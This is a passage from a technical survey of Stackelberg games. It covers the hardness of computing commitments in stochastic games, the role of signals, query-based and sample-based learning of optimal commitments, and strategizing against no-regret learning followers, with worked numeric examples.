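- If the leader picks "x", the follower can take 1 and end the game, which leaves the leader with nothing. It can also let the leader collect and move to the state for x, where it gets a discounted payoff of 1 if the leader plays "true". The follower is indifferent only if the leader is certain to play "true", and the tie rule then lets the leader collect.
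- If the leader picks "not-x", the follower can let the leader collect and get 0, or move to the state for x and hope that the leader plays "true". It lets the leader collect only if the leader is certain to play "false".

Every clause that mentions x leads to the same state for x. The leader would like to play "true" there after some clauses and "false" after others, but a stationary strategy can't depend on which clause led to the state. The leader therefore has to choose one truth value for each variable so that together they satisfy every clause, which is the 3SAT problem.

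A leader with enough memory could remember the clause and give a different answer each time. To rule this out for a leader that remembers only the last h rounds, Letchford and colleagues insert h empty states before each variable's state. For a leader with unlimited memory, they use the knapsack problem instead. Each item has a value to the leader but lowers the follower's payoff, and the follower takes part only if the total loss stays below a limit. The leader must find the most valuable set of items within that limit.

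In *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues group the results by the leader's memory and whether the leader can send the follower signals during play.

| Leader's memory | Without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|
| None (stationary) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Last h rounds | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whole history | NP-hard | Approximate solution by modified QPACE |

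Dibangoye and colleagues proved that finding the best memoryless strategy is also NP-hard when the leader is restricted to single actions.

### What signals change

A leader that can send signals commits to a rule for choosing both its actions and its signals, and each signal can be a recommended action for the follower. Conitzer and Korzhyk show that in a one-shot game with one follower, signaling does not increase the leader's expected utility. Suppose the leader sometimes recommends L and sometimes R, with a different mixed strategy for each. One recommendation gives the leader at least as much expected utility as the other, so the leader can always send that one and play the strategy that goes with it, and the follower still has the same reason to obey.

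In the 2×2 game, for example, the leader could recommend L and play U half the time, and recommend R and mix equally between U and D the other half. Its average payoff would be (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75. If it always recommended R and mixed equally, it would get 2.5, which it can also get without any signal.

In a stochastic game, dropping the worse recommendation can change what the follower does earlier. Letchford and colleagues give an example in which the follower first chooses between ending the game, which pays it 1 and the leader 0, and entering a second state with these payoffs:

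| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without signals, the follower plays L only if the leader is very likely to play U. It then expects at most 0.1 from entering, so it ends the game and the leader gets 0. With signals and no discounting, the leader can toss a coin to choose between playing U while recommending L and playing D while recommending R. The follower expects 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, so it enters, and the leader averages 1. Recommending R earns the leader nothing in the second state, but the follower would not enter that state without it.

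The timing of a signal can matter too. In another of their examples, the follower can stop at once for 2, stop one step later for 1, or continue to a final state where the leader's action gives it 3 or 0. The leader gets 2 if the follower stops at the later step and 0 otherwise. Suppose the leader chooses its final action by a coin toss and reveals the result just before the later stopping point. The follower continues if it will get 3 and stops if it would get 0, so it averages 2, which is just enough under the tie rule to keep it from stopping at once. The leader averages 1. The leader would get 0 if it revealed the result at the start or only in the final state. In the first case, the follower would stop at once if the result would give it 0 and continue to the final state otherwise. In the second, it would expect only 1.5 from continuing, so it would stop at once.

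Signals also make the computation easier. A leader with two plans can choose between them at random and tell the follower which one applies. Any weighted average of two achievable payoff pairs is then achievable, so the achievable pairs form a convex set, which linear programs can trace. Memory helps because it lets the leader threaten the harshest possible punishment if the follower disobeys.

QPACE, the algorithm of MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues, in *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, uses such sets to find correlated equilibria, which are systems of recommendations that no player gains by disobeying. It starts with a set of payoff pairs for each state that is certainly too large, then repeats three steps:

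1. For each joint action, combine the immediate payoffs with the discounted sets of the possible next states.
2. Keep only plans in which each player does at least as well by obeying as by disobeying and being punished for the rest of the game.
3. Use a linear program to find how far the remaining set extends in each of a fixed list of directions, and shrink the state's set to match.

The algorithm stops when the sets barely change. Letchford and colleagues adapt it for a Stackelberg leader by removing the leader's obedience constraints, since a committed leader can't deviate. In their tests, running time grew roughly linearly with the number of states and joint actions.

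In *Value-Set Iteration*, Gan and Majumdar (2025) object that the QPACE papers lack the formal analysis to support their main claims. They give an algorithm and prove that it brings the leader's payoff within ε of the optimum and that no follower can gain more than δ by disobeying. For n followers, its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/(εδ(1 − γ))ⁿ⁺¹. With one follower, ε = δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the last quantity is 10¹⁰, so the bound doesn't ensure that the algorithm is fast. They also prove that, with two followers, even this kind of approximation is NP-hard if the strategy must be stationary.

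*Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) gives an exact polynomial-time method for games of fixed length in which only one player moves at a time. The method first computes the worst punishment the leader can inflict on the follower from each state. The follower's payoff under that punishment is the minimum it must expect from that state to keep obeying. The leader then plans for its own highest payoff while meeting those minimums.

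### Choosing a benchmark by size

For matrix games with up to about 50 actions per player, the linear programs give an exact answer, and there is little reason to use anything else. The programs are often feasible for larger games too.

For a stochastic game with two leader actions and two or three states, trying every strategy on a grid is simpler than writing a mixed-integer program. For each strategy, the experimenter solves the follower's decision process and breaks ties in the leader's favour. With 101 probabilities per state, the grid contains 10,201 strategies for two states, about a million for three, and more than 100 million for four.

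The mixed-integer grid program extends this to about five or six states. In Vorobeychik and Singh's tests, adding a sixth state made the program almost five times slower. At that rate, ten states would have taken more than three hours per game on their 2012 setup, and more actions or grid values would increase the time further.

Programs that cover every history-dependent strategy reach their limit even sooner. Dibangoye and colleagues (2025) gave two of them ten minutes on each of five small games. Both ran out of time at two steps in three of the games and at three steps in the other two. The paper's own method solved all five games at six steps, taking 209 seconds at most. When the leader's strategy could depend only on the current state and the step number, the longest run took 4 seconds. Six steps is still short, because with a discount factor of 0.9 and payoffs of up to 3, it takes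 55 steps to bring the omitted rewards below 0.1.

Working backwards from the last step is much faster, but it can give the wrong benchmark. In the centipede game, where two players take turns either to continue or to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot, it gave the leader 1 at six steps, while the correct value was 4.67. It matched the other methods in the three games that were purely cooperative or purely competitive. Standard dynamic programming solves team games and zero-sum games with equal discount factors, so they are good tests for a learner with many states. They can't test whether the learner handles interests that only partly conflict.

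For a general game with more states, an experimenter can try to bound the answer from below and above. Evaluating any stationary strategy against a true best response gives a lower bound. If the players share a discount factor, the value with signals and full memory is an upper bound, which modified QPACE can estimate. The two bounds may be far apart. In the three-state game with the threat, the lower bound is −100 and the upper bound is at least 0.

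## Learning the best commitment from a follower's responses in a repeated matrix game

A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs can't write down the linear programs of the previous section, but it can still find the best commitment by playing the game repeatedly and watching the responses. In the simplest version, the leader knows its own payoffs, commits to a mixed strategy in each round and sees which action the follower plays. The follower always best-responds to the current commitment. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, justify this assumption by supposing that a new follower with the same payoffs arrives in each round, or that a single follower cares only about the current round. A follower that cared about later rounds might respond misleadingly to influence what the leader does in them.

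Each round is then a query in which the leader submits a mixed strategy and sees the follower's best response to it. The usual measure of a learning method is the number of queries it needs.

### Response regions and bisection

A leader strategy assigns a probability to each of the leader's actions. The set of all such strategies is a simplex, which is a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three. In the previous section, the linear program for a follower action b had one constraint for each of the follower's other actions, requiring the follower to like b at least as much as that action. Each constraint is linear, so the strategies that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. The strategies that satisfy all of them form b's response region, which is convex and has flat sides. In the 2×2 game, R's region runs from p = 0 to p = 0.5 and L's from 0.5 to 1.

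Letchford and co-authors illustrate the idea with a game in which each player has three actions. The follower gets 1 for answering U with L, M with C or D with R, and nothing otherwise, so it responds to whichever action the leader is most likely to play. The leader's own payoffs are:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The follower's responses split the triangle into three equal regions. In R's region, the leader does best by always playing D, which earns 1. In C's region, it does best by mixing all three actions equally, which earns 2/3. In L's region, it earns 4 times the probability of M, but M can't be more likely than U, so the leader does best by playing U and M half the time each, which earns 2.

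All three of these strategies are corners of their regions, because a linear payoff on a flat-sided region always reaches its maximum at a corner. Once the leader has found the boundaries, it only has to compare the commitments at a finite number of corners. It never needs to know the follower's actual payoffs. Doubling them all, for example, would not move any boundary.

The 2×2 game has a single boundary, which the leader can find by bisection. It first queries p = 0 and p = 1 and observes the responses R and L, respectively. It then repeatedly queries the midpoint of the interval and keeps the half whose ends give different responses. After k midpoint queries, the boundary lies in an interval of length 2⁻ᵏ. At the lower end the follower plays R and the leader earns 2 + p, so committing there loses at most 2⁻ᵏ in payoff, which is less than 0.001 after ten queries. The leader should commit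 to the lower end rather than estimate the boundary by the midpoint, because the midpoint may lie just past the boundary, where the leader's payoff drops to about 0.5.

The leader also loses payoff while it searches. Its regret is the total payoff it gives up compared with playing the best commitment in every round. In this game, the first two queries together add 2 to the regret, and each later query adds at most 2. Over 1,000 rounds, a leader that bisects ten times and then stays at the lower end has a regret of at most about 23, compared with 1,500 for a leader that always plays U, as in the Nash equilibrium.

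Bisection can find the boundary exactly if the payoffs have limited precision. For example, if the follower's payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the boundary is a fraction with a denominator of at most 20. Any two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/380 apart, so after nine halvings the interval can contain only one, which is the boundary. In general, the number of halvings grows in proportion to w, the number of bits needed to write a payoff.

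### Finding every boundary in a larger game

With more actions, a boundary is a line or a plane, so one point doesn't determine it. Bisecting between two known points can also fail to find the boundary between their regions, because a third region may lie in the way. For m leader actions and n follower actions, Letchford and co-authors proceed as follows:

1. Query random strategies until at least one has landed in each region.
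2. Take the whole simplex as a first overestimate of every region.
3. Query a strategy where two overestimates overlap. The response differs from at least one of the two actions concerned. Bisect between this strategy and a known point in that action's region, which gives a point on a new boundary.
4. Query the corners of a tiny simplex around that point and bisect between corners with different responses. This gives enough points to reconstruct the boundary.
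5. Cut the overestimates along the boundary and return to step 3 until none overlap.

If the smallest region takes up a share v of the simplex, the number of queries grows in proportion to

(n log n)/v + m · n² · w.

The second term is moderate, but the first can be very large because the method finds small regions only by chance. Suppose the follower in the 2×2 game has a third action that always gives it 0.5001 and gives the leader 10. This action is a best response only when p is between 0.4999 and 0.5001, so a random query finds it one time in 5,000. Bisection is much faster. A leader that bisects to find the edge of R's region, checking only whether the follower plays R, would hit a neighbouring region of that width within 13 halvings, wherever it lay.

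In security games, where a defender assigns resources to targets and an attacker strikes one of them, m can be very large. If 20 patrols can each guard one of two targets, m is 2²⁰, more than a million possible assignments. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) describes a strategy by the probability that it protects each target, because nothing else matters to the attacker. That takes 40 numbers if the patrols' targets are all different. The strategies that draw an attack on a given target still form a convex region, and each attack reveals which region the defender's strategy is in. An existing optimisation method can find the best point of a convex region by testing only whether points lie in it, provided it starts well inside the region.

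To discover new regions, the defender computes its best strategy as if the attacker could choose only among the targets it has already attacked, and leaves the others almost unguarded. An attack on one of the others reveals a new region. If the attacker still strikes a known target, Blum and co-authors prove that it would also do so under the optimal strategy, so the defender can stop looking. For n targets, the defender gets within ε of its best payoff after a number of queries proportional to

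n^6.5 · (log(n/ε) + w),

for a fixed chance of failure. They assume that every region that exists contains a ball of radius 2⁻ʷ. Some assumption of this sort is necessary: if the attacker chose the one harmless target only under a single exact set of probabilities, the defender could not expect to find it. But halving the smallest permitted radius adds only a constant to the bracket, whereas halving v in the 2009 method doubles the first term.

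Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, removed the random search for general games. Their method separates the regions it knows about and then queries the corners of each overestimate. If all the corners give the same response, the whole overestimate belongs to that action, because the regions are convex. Any other response either reveals a new action or improves what the leader knows about an old one. The number of queries grows at most in proportion to

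m · n² · w + n · C(m + n, m),

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With ten follower actions, the second term is 660 for two leader actions and about 1.8 million for ten. It is polynomial if either player's number of actions stays fixed and exponential if both grow together.

Peng and co-authors show that no method can avoid this growth, using a game in which the follower has m + 2 actions. The leader earns a large payoff only if the follower plays one particular action. That action is a best response, if ever, only in a tiny region near one of C(m, m/2) corners, and the leader doesn't know which. The possible regions don't overlap, so each query rules out at most one. There are 252 possible regions for 10 leader actions, 184,756 for 20 and about 138 billion for 40.

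Security games need fewer queries because the defender can test a strategy that leaves every undiscovered target unguarded. If the attacker still prefers a known target under that strategy, it prefers that target throughout the target's overestimate. One query therefore replaces the search through all the corners, and the total falls to about n³w queries. For ten targets, the leading factor drops from about three million to 1,000. The computation between queries may still be hard, since finding the optimal strategy in a security game is NP-hard even with known payoffs.

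### What the 2024 method corrects

Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, found that the 2019 method can fail even when all its assumptions hold. The leader may know only one point of a region, and that point may lie on the edge of the simplex. A bisection towards it can then stay in the neighbouring region until it reaches the edge, where the small simplex needed for the next step does not fit.

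They also found an error in the query count. Peng and co-authors let the leader pick random points of unlimited precision, and such a point can lie extremely close to a boundary. Bisection then has to continue until its interval is smaller than that distance, which can take about 2ʷ queries, or more than four billion for 32-bit payoffs. Bacchiocchi and co-authors draw the random points from a grid instead. A finer grid makes each bisection longer, but a coarser one makes it more likely that a point falls exactly on a boundary and the method doesn't finish. If ζ is the acceptable probability of failure, their count grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

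n² · [m⁷ · w · log(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m)].

The new method also drops several assumptions. Peng and co-authors let the leader decide how the follower breaks ties, which matters because the follower is often indifferent at the corners that the method queries. Bacchiocchi and co-authors instead query a point slightly inside each corner and prove that, if the point is close enough, querying it is enough to determine whether the action is a best response at the corner. They also don't need a minimum region size. Their method can safely ignore regions with zero volume, because some corner of a region with positive volume is always an optimal commitment. For example, if the 2×2 game has a third follower action that is a best response only at p = 0.5, that action's region is a single point, which is also a corner of R's region.

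Another way to avoid searching for tiny regions is to accept a weaker result. In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) look for a commitment that the leader can't improve much by a small change. Their method takes time polynomial in the follower's number of actions but exponential in 1/ε, and they prove that the exponential dependence is unavoidable. In security games, such a local optimum is as good as the global one. In the 2×2 game, however, always playing U is also a local optimum, because slightly lowering p reduces the leader's payoff as long as the follower keeps playing L. A local search could therefore end with a payoff of 1 instead of 2.5.

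In this setting, the follower responds to the average of past play, which rules out the earlier query methods. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) points out that a leader may need many rounds to shift that average from one query to the next.

### Noisy rewards and nearly tied responses

A learner may instead have to work out the follower's best response from data. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2021), the learner chooses both players' actions in each trial, as an experimenter with a simulator could, and observes a noisy reward for each player. This feedback and best-response queries can't replace each other, so the number of trials isn't directly comparable to the number of queries.

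Bai and co-authors begin with a leader that commits to a single action, which the follower sees. The difficulty already appears in a game with two actions per player, where every reward is 0 or 1 and the table gives the averages:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, (1 + δ)/2 | 0, (1 − δ)/2 |
| a₂ | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |

The follower answers a₁ with b₁, so the leader should play a₁ and get 1. In a second game, with the follower's two payoffs in the top row swapped, the follower answers a₁ with b₂. This gives the leader 0, so the leader should play a₂ and get 1/2. A leader that mistakes either game for the other gets 1/2 less than it could.

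Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/δ² samples, or 10,000 if δ is 0.01, so for any number of samples, some δ is too small to detect. Bai and co-authors prove that for every sample size and every algorithm, there is a 2×2 game in which the algorithm loses at least 1/2 with probability at least one third. More data will still eventually settle any one game with a positive δ.

They therefore measure how much the leader could lose from nearly tied responses. Let φ₀(a) be the leader's payoff from a when the follower best-responds and breaks ties against the leader. Let φ_ε(a) be its lowest payoff from a when the follower may choose any action within ε of its best. Then

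gap_ε = maxₐ φ₀(a) − maxₐ φ_ε(a).

In the first game above, the gap is 1/2 when ε is at least δ and 0 when ε is smaller. The algorithm samples every pair of actions equally often and treats every follower action whose estimated payoff is within 3ε/4 of the highest as a possible response. It then chooses the leader action with the highest estimated worst-case payoff over those responses. With about mn/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, it gets within gap_ε + ε of the optimum. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better.

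The same sample count holds when the leader commits to a mixed strategy, and mixing can make the gap much smaller. In the 2×2 game from the earlier sections, the leader gives up slightly more than ε/2 to make the follower prefer R by more than ε, so the gap is ε/2. Mixing doesn't help in the pair of games above, because the follower's payoffs from b₁ and b₂ differ by δ times the probability of a₁, which is at most δ. An experimenter can therefore check whether some commitment near the optimum makes the follower clearly prefer the desired response.

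The gap can be small in purely cooperative or purely competitive games, because responses that give the follower nearly the same payoff also give the leader nearly the same payoff. The gap is specific to Stackelberg learning. About mn/ε² samples are enough to find an approximate Nash equilibrium of a matrix game without this extra loss.

Bai and co-authors extend the result to a follower that goes through a decision process of H steps and S states after the leader has chosen its action. For small ε, the main term in the number of episodes is H⁵S²mn/ε². With ten steps and ten states, this is ten million times the count for the one-step game, although their lower bound doesn't show that a factor this large is necessary.

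### Followers whose payoffs change between rounds

A leader may meet followers with different payoffs. Suppose a second type of follower in the 2×2 game gets 3 instead of 1 at (U, L), so that it plays R only when p is at most 0.25. Committing to p = 0.25 earns 2.25 against both types. Committing to p = 0.5 earns 2.5 against the first type but 0.5 against the second, so it is better only if fewer than one in eight followers are of the second type. The leader therefore has to learn how common each type is, as well as where each type's boundaries lie.

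If the leader knows every type's payoffs, it can learn a good commitment without assuming anything about the order in which the types arrive. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2025) describes a 2015 result by Balcan and other co-authors that uses the Hedge algorithm on a carefully chosen set of mixed strategies. Hedge gives each strategy a weight, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and after each round raises the weights of the strategies that would have done well. The leader's average payoff approaches that of the best single commitment in hindsight.

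*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) covers several followers whose types come from an unknown distribution. Five followers with three types each have 243 possible type combinations. But if the types are independent and the leader sees them after each round, regret over T rounds grows only as √(15T), or as √(mT) if the leader has m < 15 actions. If the leader sees only the followers' actions, regret still grows as √T, but it is multiplied by a factor that can be exponentially large.

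Seeing only the follower's actions hurts the leader much more when it doesn't know the types' payoffs. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, construct about 2²ʷ games, where w is the number of bits in each payoff. Each game has its own small region where every type plays the only action that benefits the leader. Outside that region, the leader sees the same feedback in all the games, so it may have to search the regions one by one. Its worst-case regret is on the order of 2²ʷ, or 2⁶⁴ for 32-bit payoffs, even with a small fixed number of actions and types.

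If the leader learns each follower's type after the round, regret falls to about √T for a fixed number of leader actions. The algorithm of Bollini and co-authors works in epochs, each with a target error ε. In each epoch, it uses about 1/ε² rounds to estimate how common the types are, ignores types too rare to matter, and finds the regions of the others with an adapted version of the 2024 query method. It then keeps only commitments within about ε of the best and halves ε. An epoch lasts about 1/ε² rounds and loses about ε per round, so it adds about 1/ε to the regret. This amount doubles with each epoch, so the total is proportional to the regret of the last epoch, which is about √T because ε has fallen to about 1/√T by then.

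StackelUCB, the algorithm of Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents*, handles unknown responses and types that arrive in any order, provided the leader sees the type after each round. It assumes that similar leader strategies and similar types produce similar responses, with a known function measuring the similarity. In each round, the algorithm:

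1. picks a leader strategy at random according to its current weights;
2. observes the follower's type and a noisy measurement of its response;
3. uses the data from earlier rounds to compute a range of plausible responses by that type to every available strategy;
4. assigns each strategy the highest reward that any response in its range would give, and updates the weights as Hedge does.

Because the algorithm uses the highest plausible reward, it tries strategies whose effects are still uncertain. Its regret has one part that grows as √(T log N), where N is the number of strategies it chooses among, and another that comes from having to learn the response function. With a single known follower type, the first part disappears and the leader plays the strategy with the highest optimistic reward.

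The smoothness assumption suits followers whose responses change gradually, such as drivers adjusting their routes. It doesn't fit the 2×2 game, where the response jumps from R to L at p = 0.5, so the regret bound doesn't apply there. *Riemannian Manifold Learning for Stackelberg Games with Neural Flow Representations* (Liu, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to map each pair of actions to a point on a sphere and assumes that both players' rewards are linear in that representation. Standard bandit algorithms, which learn from the rewards of the actions they try, can then search for the best leader action. Whether the guarantee holds in a given game depends on how well the learned map satisfies the linearity assumption.

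### Information that helps predict the follower

The leader may also see some information, called the context, before it commits, such as the season or recent reports of poaching in a wildlife park. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris describe a 2024 result by Harris and co-authors that regret can grow more slowly than T if either the contexts or the follower types are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If an adversary chooses both, the leader may keep losing a constant amount per round.

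For the more favourable case, *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025) reduced the growth of regret under bandit feedback from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2). Over a million rounds, regret falls from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring other factors. In each round, a standard bandit algorithm outputs a list of payoffs instead of a strategy, and the leader then finds a mixed strategy that produces those payoffs.

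Balcan, Fragkia and Harris consider an adversary that chooses the contexts freely, while an unknown rule determines the follower's type from the context. The leader knows a set of candidate rules that includes the right one. It also knows each type's payoffs and sees the follower's type after each round. The obvious approach is to predict the type and play the best commitment against it. The Littlestone dimension of this set of rules is the number of wrong predictions that the best learner makes in the worst case.

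But a wrong prediction doesn't always reduce the leader's payoff much. If one type in the 2×2 game switches to L at p = 0.50 and another at 0.49, a leader that always commits to 0.49 needs no predictions and loses at most 0.01 per round. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris construct a case in which the Littlestone dimension is infinite and the leader can still learn to play optimally. They define a Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension that measures mistakes by how much payoff the leader loses, and prove that it gives an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable regret.

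## When the follower is learning too

The query methods of the previous section need a follower that best-responds immediately to each new commitment. A follower that learns from play adapts more slowly, and its response may still reflect what the leader did hundreds of rounds earlier. The payoff the leader can achieve then depends on how the follower learns as well as on the follower's payoffs.

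### Repeating the commitment

A follower's regret after T rounds is the payoff it missed by not playing the best single action throughout:

regret = max_b Σₜ [u_F(aₜ, b) − u_F(aₜ, bₜ)],

where aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actions in round t. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T against any opponent, so its average regret per round goes to zero. With the Hedge algorithm, for example, regret grows as √T.

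*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a leader that knows the game can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret follower. The leader repeats its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the intended response. Such an adjustment exists if no follower action is weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of the other actions always does at least as well.

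In the 2×2 game, the leader again plays U with probability 0.5 − δ, which lowers its payoff by δ per round. Each round in which the follower plays L instead of R adds 2δ to the follower's expected regret. If that regret is at most √T, the follower plays L in at most √T/(2δ) rounds on average, and each of those rounds lowers the leader's payoff by 2. The leader's total loss is therefore at most δT + √T/δ. Setting δ = T^(−1/4) makes this bound 2T^(3/4). The leader then averages at least 2.3 per round over 10,000 rounds and at least 2.48 over 100 million.

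The leader can't average more than its Stackelberg value of 2.5 in the long run, because a no-regret follower, like a best-responding one, gets at least about 0.5 per round and the two players' payoffs add up to at most 3. Deng and co-authors prove that the Stackelberg value is also the limit in every other game where the follower has two actions, and in every constant-sum game.

The same limit holds in any game if the follower has no swap regret. Swap regret measures how much the follower could have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played that action, for example by playing M whenever it played R. If this gain is negligible, each follower action is nearly a best response to the leader's average play over the rounds where the follower played it. The leader can't beat the Stackelberg value in any of these groups of rounds, so it can't beat that value overall.

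A leader that also runs a no-swap-regret algorithm may earn much less. In the 2×2 game, it would end up with the Nash payoff of 1. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) proved in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that in almost every game without a Nash equilibrium in single actions, at least one of two no-swap-regret learners would do better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy.

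### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Many common learning rules, including Hedge, are mean-based, which means they favour the actions that would have earned the most so far. If one action would have earned over γT less than another so far, the follower plays it with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The simplest example is fictitious play, in which the follower best-responds to the leader's average past play, but it does not guarantee low regret against every opponent.

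Deng and co-authors show that a leader can exploit such a follower by changing its strategy over time. In a version of their game, the payoffs are:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The leader wants to play Bottom against Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the follower prefers Mid. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the leader more than 0.

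Now suppose the follower uses fictitious play for 1,000 rounds, and the leader plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. In the first half, the follower plays Left and the leader gets 0. By the end of it, Left would have earned the follower a total of 5, Mid −500 and Right 0. Left's total falls below Right's within six rounds of Bottom, but Mid's takes all 500 to catch up. The follower therefore plays Right in 494 rounds, and the leader averages about 0.99.

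No single action played for the whole game would have earned the follower noticeably more, so its regret is close to zero. But its swap regret is large, because playing Mid in those 494 rounds would have earned it 494.

Planning such a sequence is computationally hard in general. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sequence whose average reward per round is within a certain constant of the best, even if the leader knows the game and the follower's exact learning rule. The result covers a broad class of mean-based followers and holds even if the leader can play mixed strategies. The proof uses games built from graphs. Each vertex is a source of reward that the leader must prepare before collecting from it, and preparing two connected vertices limits how much the leader can collect from them.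 A high-reward sequence therefore identifies a large set of vertices with no edges between them, and finding such a set is NP-hard.

Zero-sum games are much easier because the leader only has to best-respond to the follower's current mixture in each round. This earns at least the value of the game. The leader cannot earn more than that value plus the follower's regret, whatever sequence it plays.

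### How quickly the follower forgets

A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs has to learn the Stackelberg strategy. It can imitate a query for the follower's best response by repeating a commitment until the follower settles on one. How long this takes depends on how much weight the follower gives to earlier rounds.

Brown and co-authors measure the follower's learning by its adaptive regret, the largest regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds. If adaptive regret stays low, as it does for online gradient descent, the follower can't keep playing a poor response for long, whatever happened earlier. The leader can then treat the follower as an approximate best responder. If a method that queries best responses needs Q queries, the leader gets within ε of the Stackelberg value in a number of rounds polynomial in Q/ε, provided no response region is extremely small.

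Against an arbitrary no-regret follower, their bound is a polynomial in 1/ε raised to the power Q, because each new commitment may have to outweigh everything the leader did before. If each commitment had to make up 90% of the history, for example, every query would make the history ten times longer, and ten queries would take about ten billion rounds.

This problem does not arise in the 2×2 game because successive bisection points get closer together. If the leader has played U in 480 of 1,000 rounds, another 40 rounds of U bring U's share to exactly one half.

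Brown and co-authors construct larger games in which a leader with M actions cannot avoid needing a number of rounds exponential in M against a mean-based follower. The follower has safe actions that do fairly well against several leader actions at once, and it keeps playing them until a single leader action dominates the history. Until then, the leader learns nothing about the best response to that action. Against a no-swap-regret follower in the same games, a polynomial number of rounds is enough.

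### Settling for a local optimum

The method of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues for local Stackelberg equilibria, introduced in the previous section, avoids large changes to the follower's history. It looks for a strategy x that the leader can't improve by more than εδ by moving a distance of at most δ, where distance is the sum of the changes in the action probabilities. The leader controls its average past play, and a mean-based follower's action shows which response region that average is in. The algorithm works as follows:

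1. Move the average towards the best point of the current region, as far as the leader knows the region's boundaries.
2. If the follower's response changes on the way, use bisection to locate the boundary, add it to the known ones and return to step 1.
3. When the region offers no further gain, move close to its edge and look for neighbouring regions. After finding one, search only along the boundary with it, which removes one dimension from the search and makes very thin regions easier to find.
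4. Move into a neighbouring region if it pays more. Otherwise, stop.

With m leader actions and n follower actions, the number of rounds is at most a polynomial in m, n and two measures of the regions' shape, times a factor of order e^(1/(εδ)). The polynomial part relies on the boundaries not being nearly parallel or crowded together, which holds with high probability after a small random change to the follower's payoffs.

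The bound on the number of rounds is exponential because of the averaging. In round t, the leader can move its average by only about 1/t, so its payoff may rise by as little as εδ/t. Over T rounds, these gains add up to about εδ · log T. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the search must end by the time this sum reaches 1, which happens when T is about e^(1/(εδ)).

With ε = δ = 0.1, that is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so the bound doesn't show that the method is practical even at modest accuracy. The paper's lower bound of e^(C/ε) rounds, for some constant C, uses a chain of regions that the leader must cross in sequence. This construction needs at least 1/ε⁵ leader actions, so the lower bound doesn't rule out faster methods for small games.

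### When both players learn from noisy rewards

*Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither player knows its own payoffs at the start. Each round, the leader picks a single action, the follower sees it and responds, and each player observes only its own noisy reward. The paper proves that no pair of learning algorithms can guarantee both players their Stackelberg payoffs. In the worst case, at least one player keeps falling short of its Stackelberg payoff by a constant amount per round.

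The two nearly identical games from the previous section illustrate this. The Stackelberg outcome gives the leader 1 and the follower about 0.5 in the first game, and the leader 0.5 and the follower 1 in the second. If the difference δ between the follower's nearly tied payoffs is much smaller than 1/√T, the players can't tell within T rounds which game they are in, so they behave almost identically in both. But the leader must nearly always play a₁ to get its 1 in the first game, and nearly always play a₂ for the follower to get its 1 in the second.

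Donahue and co-authors therefore use a lower benchmark, based on what each player would earn if the other's choices were slightly suboptimal. Both players can keep their regret against this benchmark to about T^(2/3), and no pair of algorithms can do better in general. If both players explore for a while and then commit to what looked best, the leader's estimates include the follower's random exploration and can stay wrong, so the paper's algorithms have the leader start learning only after the follower has partly settled. If the players agree on which outcomes differ substantially, the leader does not need to wait, and regret falls to about √T.

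### Followers that mislead the leader

The followers discussed so far don't try to influence what the leader learns. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) points out that many earlier studies consider only the leader's side and assume the leader has access to the follower's best responses. A follower that knows the leader is learning from its actions may have good reason not to reveal its best responses.

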